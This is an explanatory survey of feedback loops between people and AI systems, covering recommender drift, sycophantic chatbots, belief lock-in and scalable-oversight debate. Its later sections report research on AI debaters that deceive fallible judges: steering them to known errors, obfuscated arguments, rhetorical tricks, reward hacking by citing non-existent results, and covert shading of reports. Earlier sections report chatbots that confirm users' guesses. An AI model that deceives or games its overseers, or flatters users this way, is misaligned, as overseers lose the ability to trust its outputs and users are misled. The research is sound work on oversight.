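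Finally, simulated users don't have friends, newspapers or other websites that could dilute the effect of a feed, as real people do. In Jiang and colleagues' model, an interest changes only when the system shows the item. Other sources can also lead people to extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues cite research that tracked people's web browsing and found that they often reached videos through links on other sites rather than through YouTube's recommendations.

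### What counts as the truth when tastes change

Users liked one of videos A and B more, and the site could find out which by collecting better data. But if the feed changes what people like, someone has to decide which of their tastes the system should serve. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the unpenalized long-term system was the best of the three by users' tastes at the time and the worst by their initial tastes. More clicks can't settle which measure is right, because people click according to their current tastes. If a system led everyone to like whatever it had most of, it would get plenty of clicks, and users would sincerely say they liked what they saw.

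Using people's initial tastes as the target would count learning to enjoy opera as harm, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. Ideally, they would compare a system's effect with how people's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody can observe that, so they use the random feed as a substitute. The random feed has no goal, but it still influences people, and tastes drifted under it in the simulation too. They therefore treat a large departure from these baselines as a reason to investigate a system, not as proof that it did harm.

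The problem can arise even if tastes stay the same. The users who stayed up with celebrity videos may have liked them, in which case the system had corrected an error about their tastes. But someone can enjoy a video at 2 a.m. and still wish they had gone to bed. The platform can't learn this from users' clicks at night, but it could ask them during the day how late they want to stay up.

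## People and language models that learn from each other

A recommender system chooses among existing items, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each user. Suppose many people wrongly believe that a supplement prevents colds. They mention this belief in their chats and give high ratings to answers that agree. A developer trains the next model on those chats and ratings, so that model recommends the supplement more often. Its answers convince more people, and the developer then uses their chats and ratings to help train the following model.

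This resembles adaptive querying because what the model writes next depends on earlier judgements. But often users decide what to ask and the developer collects whatever they write, so there may be no selection rule to replace with a random one. The main danger is that the judges have learned from the system they judge, like shoppers who see a product's average rating before giving their own.

### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

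Sometimes a chatbot does choose what to show a person based on their earlier answers. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even, and rated their confidence. The chatbot then showed another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. Someone who guesses "add two each time" will think 8-10-12 confirms the guess, whereas 2-8-14 refutes it.

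The 557 participants used GPT-5.1 with one of five sets of instructions, four of which appear here.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The choice of examples caused much of the error, since people found the rule five times as often with random sequences.

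Even a perfectly rational person can be misled this way if they assume the examples are a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such people doesn't change after the first sequence, much as in iterated learning. Each person, however, grows more confident in their own first guess.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A chatbot can also create false confidence by repeating a report that a person has already seen. Suppose a reader considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, so the claim now has a probability of 80%. The reader tells a chatbot about the report, and the chatbot later includes it in a summary. A friend then forwards another summary of the same report. If the reader counts all three as separate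 evidence, the odds become

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 98%. Three sources seem to agree, but there is only one report.

Suppose two more independent reports, each as strong as the first, count against the claim. The correct odds are $4/16$, or 1 to 4, which makes the claim 20% likely. The reader who counted the first report three times gets $64/16$, or 4 to 1, and still considers the claim 80% likely.

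### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of double counting could mislead a whole population. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and they hypothesize that feedback between people and models will eventually lead a population to confident false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In the mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one language model estimate an unknown number. In every round, each makes a new, unbiased measurement with random error. Each person combines their own measurements with the language model's latest estimate, and the language model combines its own with everyone's latest estimates. But people don't realize that the language model's estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence again. The language model then learns from their overconfident estimates.

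The amount of evidence behind an estimate is its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. Let $p_t$ be the precision of anyone's own measurements after $t$ rounds, $q_t$ the precision that each person claims for their combined estimate, and $Q_t$ the same for the language model. Then

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 Q_t, \qquad Q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 q_t.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is how much the language model trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the language model. A value of 1 means taking the other's claimed precision at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

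Each trip from the people to the language model and back therefore multiplies the weight of evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this number is below 1, old evidence fades and everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. The estimates then lock in the errors of the early rounds, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging to the truth is zero.

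With 100 people, lock-in requires only that both trust values exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this condition weak but add that it may not hold in very large groups, because people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

The theorem doesn't imply that the final estimate is far from the truth. With 100 people, equal trust in both directions and a multiplier of 1.1, the first 20 rounds keep about 61% of the weight forever. But because the measurements are unbiased, the errors in even the early ones mostly cancel, and the final error is typically about 2% of a single measurement's error. An early mistake that everyone shares would do far more damage. If everyone's measurements were too high by the same amount for 20 rounds and unbiased from then on, the group would keep about 61% of that error permanently, whereas without the loop, later measurements would gradually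 remove it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. On every topic, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 represent opposing views.

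The prompts made this outcome more likely by requiring the authority to pick one of the existing opinions and the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents also received no new evidence. Because the topics are matters of opinion, the simulations show how a group can lose its variety of views, but not that it comes to believe something false.

### Conversations before and after a model update

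To look for the loop in real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and to pick out those related to morality, politics or religion. They then arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is

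$$D = 1 - \frac{\ln E[T/T_{uv}]}{\ln T},$$

where $T$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $T_{uv}$ is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. If that branch always held 1% of a tree with a million concepts, $D$ would be 0.67. It is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are all the same.

The diversity of value-related concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. There was enough data to test three of the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, and the trend bent downwards at all three. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language and other differences. All six variants of this analysis linked the switches to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure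 was not one of them (p = 0.07).

The argument for causation is that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch probably comes from the switch. But a new version can differ from the old one in many ways. If it is better at programming, for example, people may start writing about different things even if its developer used no recent user data to train it. At best, then, the bends show that models affect what people write, but not that this writing affects later models. The analysis also assumes that WildChat's users resemble the people whose data went into training. And people who write about fewer topics don't necessarily hold fewer opinions, let alone false ones.

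Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest randomized experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. To test the whole loop, a company could randomly assign users to models that differ only in whether they were trained on recent user data.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied influence within conversations using 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The user's delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's, while the chatbot's had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the user's. The largest influence overall was the lasting effect of the chatbot's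 earlier messages on its later ones.

This analysis can't prove causation either. For example, a user's worsening illness could make the messages on both sides more delusional. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so we can't tell from the data how common such loops are.

### People who learn a model's bias

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that a biased AI system can change people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

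The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The network could do the task well, reaching 96% accuracy when trained on correct labels, but it exaggerated the bias in the human answers because they were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. The maximizing learners in the two-language example amplified a small bias in the same way.

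In the last stage, new participants judged 300 sets each. After each answer they saw a partner's answer and could change their own. The partner's answers came from either the biased network or people who had learned from the first group's answers, and in two of the four conditions the researchers lied to participants about the source. Each condition had 50 participants. The table shows how often they chose "more sad" before seeing the partner's answer.

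| Actual partner | Partner according to the researchers | First 50 sets | Last 50 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | No clear change | No clear change |

So participants learned the bias instead of just copying individual answers. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI contributed to this. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements when they knew their partner was an AI, compared with 11% when they knew it was a person.

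The same process can improve judgement. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to the starting point.

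The experiment with faces traced a bias from people to a network and back to people. Nobody then retrained the network on the more biased answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing.

Glickman and Sharot also left open how long the effect lasts. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings reduce this effect. Participants classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease, first 60 with the help of a biased AI and then 25 alone. They picked up less of the AI's bias when told that 20% of its advice was wrong than when told that 80% was correct. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but warned participants who had the AI's advice still made more mistakes than participants who had no AI.

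People adjust their trust in a chatbot better when they can check its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively. Known-answer queries can therefore lower people's trust in an unreliable model ($\lambda_2$ in Qiu and colleagues' notation).

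### Models retrained on their own outputs

If each round of training exaggerated a model's tendencies, as the network did with the sad faces, a small bias could grow without further input from people. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that this rarely happens in language models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

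The researchers trained models to show one of seven traits: mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, or misalignment, which included giving harmful advice. Each model's outputs then became training data for the next. A language model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

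When each new model started from the original one and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers, the trait mostly persisted or faded. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of the trait but almost disappeared in runs that began with 26. The researchers repeated one of the successful runs ten times with different random numbers, and none of the repeats showed the same growth. In the same test for sycophancy, five out of ten did. When models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also tended to make these models incoherent, and one eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

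The results may differ partly because the network that judged faces always gave its best guess, whereas these language models sampled their answers.

The main exception was *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the latest model, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth disappeared in all but one configuration, where it stopped after the second cycle.

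This exception is also the closest to Qiu and colleagues' loop, since it represents users who always prefer the newest model's answers. But the researchers assumed that preference, and no people took part. Real users might stop liking a trait once it became extreme. If users' tastes followed the model, restarting from the original model would remove what had built up in training, but new ratings would still reflect what users had learned from the later model. The experiments used small datasets and two model families, so larger training runs might behave differently.

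### Keeping track of where reports came from

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, a study from October 2026, trained language models not to count a repeated report as new evidence. Each prompt contained reports about a yes-or-no question, the past accuracy of each source, and links showing which reports repeated earlier ones. The correct answer counts each original observation once. If a source was right in eight past cases and wrong in two, for example, the method estimates its reliability as

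$$\frac{8+1}{10+2} = 75\%.$$

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a "yes" from this source makes "yes" 75% likely. Eight reports that repeat this "yes" should leave the probability at 75%. A new observation should change the probability by the same amount whether or not the repeats came first.

The new method trains the model directly on these two rules by comparing its answers to related prompts. The researchers tested it on two models with about four billion parameters each, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. With ordinary training on correct probabilities, eight repeats shifted Qwen's log-odds by 1.01 on average, enough to raise a probability of 75% to 89%. With the new method, the shift was 0.09, which would raise 75% to 77%. Phi improved by a similar amount. The models still responded to new observations about as accurately as before, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore later reports.

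Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which a more confident model made people repeat its report more often. After three rounds, the new method reduced the various errors by 65% to 91%.

However, the prompts used for ordinary training never included a report that merely repeated another, so some of the improvement may come just from seeing such examples. The method also needs correct links between reports, which ordinary conversations rarely include. A user who repeats something from a chatbot's answer last month may not remember where they read it.

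## Debates decided by a judge with systematic errors

A feed or a chatbot can mislead a judge without anyone intending it, but debaters try to win by choosing what the judge has to decide. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debates to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters are usually two copies of the same model. A person or a weaker model judges the debate, and the winner gets the reward.

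### How a debate narrows a question

Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements until the judge decides who gave more true and useful information. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

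The method can in theory settle much larger questions. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to a billion, and also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after 30 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, which is easy.

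This final question is the query. The judge may rule only once per debate, so debaters adapt their choice of query mainly through training, as they learn from earlier rulings which final questions they tend to win.

Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as a claim to test, since whether it holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

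### Steering towards a mistake

Suppose Alice's claim is true only if 100 smaller statements are all true, and Bob picks the one that the judge will rule on. The judge gets each statement wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, and would repeat the mistake however often anyone asked. The chance that she is wrong about at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If Bob is dishonest and knows which statements the judge gets wrong, he can defeat a true claim 63% of the time, even though the judge evaluates 99% of statements correctly. We could stop him by choosing the final question at random, but then false claims would nearly always survive. The table assumes that a false claim contains exactly one false statement.

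| Who chooses the final question | A true claim loses | A false claim wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 1% | 98% |
| A dishonest opponent who knows the judge's errors | 63% | – |
| An honest opponent who knows the false statement | – | 1% |

Debate works because the opponent chooses the question, but that choice also makes even a small error rate in the judge's decisions dangerous. Random queries were often a safe fallback in the earlier cases, but here they would remove the choice that debate depends on.

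A dishonest Alice can search for the judge's errors too. If she can think of 100 different arguments for a false claim, each with one false step, there is again a 63% chance that the judge would miss the false step in at least one of them.

Real errors tend to cluster. If the 100 statements fell into ten groups of ten, and the judge got each group either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error would fall to about 10%. But if the judge got a group wrong, backup evidence from that group would be useless, because the judge would misjudge it too.

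The debaters don't need to know anything about the judge when training starts, because reward makes whatever wins more common, including final questions that the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI systems that do safety research: training pressure leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training rewards debaters for triggering the judge's errors, whereas a developer selecting comparisons for a reward model can trigger them by accident.

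### What an honest debater can do about it

Suppose Alice argues, correctly, that a patient with a cold doesn't need antibiotics. Bob steers the debate to the patient's green mucus, because the judge wrongly believes green mucus means a bacterial infection.

Alice can explain that this is a mistake because the color comes from white blood cells, which also fight viruses. She needs a turn to do this, and the judge has to find her explanation more convincing than the judge's old belief. The original rules help because the debate continues until one side thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind.

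Alice could also point to other evidence, such as a negative test for bacteria. But in the original game a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses, so she has to build her case on several independent pieces of evidence from the start, and some true claims don't have that many.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people and described two more defences. The first is to ask in every round which answer the statements so far support. Alice could use this question to accept that the mucus is green but deny that this matters, if the judge can follow the distinction. The second is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that hasn't seen what came later in the debate. If the copy of Bob admits that viral colds also cause green mucus, Alice can quote it. Cross-examination catches a liar who has to contradict himself,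 but not one who tells a consistent story that the judge already believes.

Finally, Alice could ask for a second judge, which helps only if the second judge doesn't share the misconception.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's main finding was a problem that arises even when the judge makes no mistakes. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater says that a reliable test shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no factors at all.

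Both debaters know that one of these two statements is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to locate the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost certainly end up in a part without factors, where the dishonest debater is right. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw.

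They doubt that this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs, and couldn't find a way for a judge to tell them from honest ones. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees many steps, one debater who says there is probably a flaw somewhere and another who says there probably isn't. Someone who checks ten of 1,000 steps will find a single flaw only 1% of the time.

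The honest arguments were fragile too, because in Barnes and Christiano's examples the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that they are all correct.

### Rewarding debaters for finding wrong estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

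1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until the question is small enough for the judge.

If Alice says Bob's last estimate is too low, she receives the claim's truth value (1 or 0) minus the estimate. If she says it is too high, she receives the estimate minus the truth value. Bob loses whatever she gains. In earlier rounds, there are similar payments when Bob's estimates for the subclaims don't fit his estimate for the claim they support. Alice also gets an initial reward, which is larger on average when Bob considers her answer more probable.

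Suppose Alice presents 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says just that, which means that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true but the whole argument fails. Alice can only pick a subclaim at random. If she says that 99% is too low, her average payment is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Saying that it is too high also earns her nothing on average. Bob has defeated the argument without finding the flaw.

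But suppose all 100 subclaims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice picks any subclaim, says 99% is too low, and scores 0.01. This small reward is the only difference between an honest and a dishonest argument, so training would need many debates to detect it.

The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. In the chain of 100 steps, making one random step false gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong but always changes the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 100. For the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do, $\rho$ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies have to be wrong to overturn it.

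An honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and one in 100 million if $\rho$ is 100.

The guarantee also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim in her argument. If she has no stable argument that she can fully answer, she loses even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Their other theorem, which doesn't need stability, shows that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average payoff low with computing power comparable to hers. However, the bound on the work he needs grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so a long argument has to be split into many levels with a few subclaims each.

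The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it and have since joined as authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026.

In both theorems, the judge's final answer counts as the truth. If the last question is whether green mucus means a bacterial infection, and the judge wrongly says yes, the payments reward the debater who predicted that answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions.

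### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests a rule for debates where the judge makes a limited number of systematic mistakes and nobody knows which answers are mistaken. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of some collection of questions. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any others, but only on a share $\epsilon$ of the questions.

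If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can use the rule to correct every mistake that would have helped her. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use the rule to add mistakes, so she can win only with an argument that survives them. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and 100 final questions, Bob can change one answer, which is enough to break a chain of 100 necessary steps. But if Alice claims that most of 100 studies support a drug, and 67 do, she still has at least 65 after one error by the judge and one change by Bob.

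The rule protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones. Irving points out that much depends on which collection of questions the 1% refers to. If it refers to a million questions that people ordinarily face, Bob can change 10,000 answers, including all 100 in this debate, so he can get any true claim rejected. If it refers to the 100 questions in this debate, he can change only one. But a judge with a good record on ordinary questions might be wrong about far more than one of these 100, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people seldom face.

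A reader of the post raised the related objection that, for any specific question, the answers that matter are a tiny share of all answers, so Bob could change every one of them. The reader also asked how to measure $\epsilon$ without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could check some of the judge's answers. Otherwise, developers could raise $\epsilon$ until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". That method would show how much error the debates can tolerate, but not how much error the judge makes.

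In practice, Bob also can't write out a list of all the answers he wants to change, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question reaches the judge, Cliff decides whether Bob may change the answer, then returns to his saved state so that he can't adapt to the debate. The organizers can ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't allow too many changes. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which of the judge's answers might matter, which could be very hard.

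### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Theory can predict what follows if judges err in certain ways, but only experiments can show how real judges respond to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

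In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In the other half, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random, a format called *consultancy*. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after each session.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
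| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped mainstream and skeptical judges equally, by about seven points. The paper highlights debate's 15-point advantage over a single adviser for mainstream judges, but half of this comes from the adviser making their judgments worse. For skeptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

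The adviser's average effect was close to zero because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. We calculate from the paper's figures that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with an incorrect one. At these rates, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than the debates did. The comparison therefore favors debate when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, which is the situation debate is meant for.

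Mainstream judges also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with one adviser (22.9%).

However, the two groups were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so their general views of the pandemic had little effect on how often they were wrong. The study shows that debate works for people with strong beliefs, but it is a weaker test of whether debate corrects mistakes caused by those beliefs.

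### Beliefs that lead to wrong answers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed their questions so that a false general belief would lead to a false specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt with early research rather than an existing market. About half of the judges began with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, making three statements each.

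The table shows the accuracy of people and of several language models. None of these models had instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

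The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. With a single adviser, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but not far. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, which, with only about 90 judges in this condition, is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate. The researchers also told models to adopt true or false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then held slightly more firmly to whichever belief it was given. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. As Carro and colleagues point out, the models were instructed both to keep their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so these figures partly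 measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

Debate seems to work best when the debaters know something that the judge can't find out alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see, and debate made the judges considerably more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested questions without hidden information, and on those, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

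Knowledge that people have and the model lacks can also inflate results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed earlier work on simple ways for people to check a model's answers. They found that some of the methods' success probably came from this advantage, which will shrink as models improve.

### Persuasive tricks in detective stories

A debater can also win by exploiting how people weigh arguments, whatever they believe about the topic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, contain more jargon or logical fallacies, or emphasize an early piece of information more. They rewrote the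 right and wrong sides equally often, and 369 people each judged one debate.

The tricks raised the win rate of the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to take a side from winning half its debates to winning about 59%. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but each one alone could be due to chance.

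This is good evidence that a debate doesn't make people immune to rhetoric. Whether rhetoric "compromises" debate is less clear, because the opponent's statements stayed the same after the rewrite. Nobody pointed out the new fallacies or complained about the jargon, as an honest debater should. The experiment also used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, and none in the other direction, so these tricks might have less effect on average. But a debater trained on thousands of verdicts could find better tricks than these four.

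### Training debaters against a fallible judge

In nearly all of these experiments, the debaters never learned from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train debaters this way, using mathematics problems and a language model as the judge. A single model trained to get high scores from the judge directly learned *reward hacking*, which here means convincing the judge without solving the problem. Training with debate reduced reward hacking.

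The judge's instructions in the full paper suggest some of the tricks models try. The judge must ignore persuasive language and reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the model "might attempt to cite non-existent results as facts". Such instructions can protect only against known tricks. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026, in which training with debate made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

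Even a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the judge has learned only what she should. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who wins honestly but also wants to influence the judge's view of something else. Many sets of true statements may be enough to win, and the debater can choose one that serves this second aim. The paper shows this mathematically for a protocol in which one debater reports probabilities and the other may dispute them. The judge overturns only reports that are off by more than a certain margin, so the first debater can shade every report slightly without losing. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

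### One judge's belief or everybody's

In the experiments with people, some judges started with the right belief and others with the wrong one, and both groups could accept the evidence against the wrong belief. A debate can correct such a belief by presenting that evidence. If all judges share an error in how they weigh evidence, such as trusting the longer argument, they will also make that error when they weigh the honest debater's correction.

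Adding judges reduces the effect of independent errors but not of errors the judges share. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. If they all get the same 40% of questions wrong, their majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more judges with the same errors doesn't change that.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three. When the copies discussed the case, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, from 58.3% to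 64.3%.

Training debaters can completely hide an error that the judges share. If every judge believes that green mucus means a bacterial infection, a debater who denies it will usually lose. Both debaters will then learn to recommend antibiotics from the start, and since they agree, neither will raise the evidence that could have changed the judges' minds. This would be a biased consensus among the judges and the debaters, and further debates in front of similar judges would strengthen it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could measure how often their models fooled the judge because the mathematics problems had known answers.
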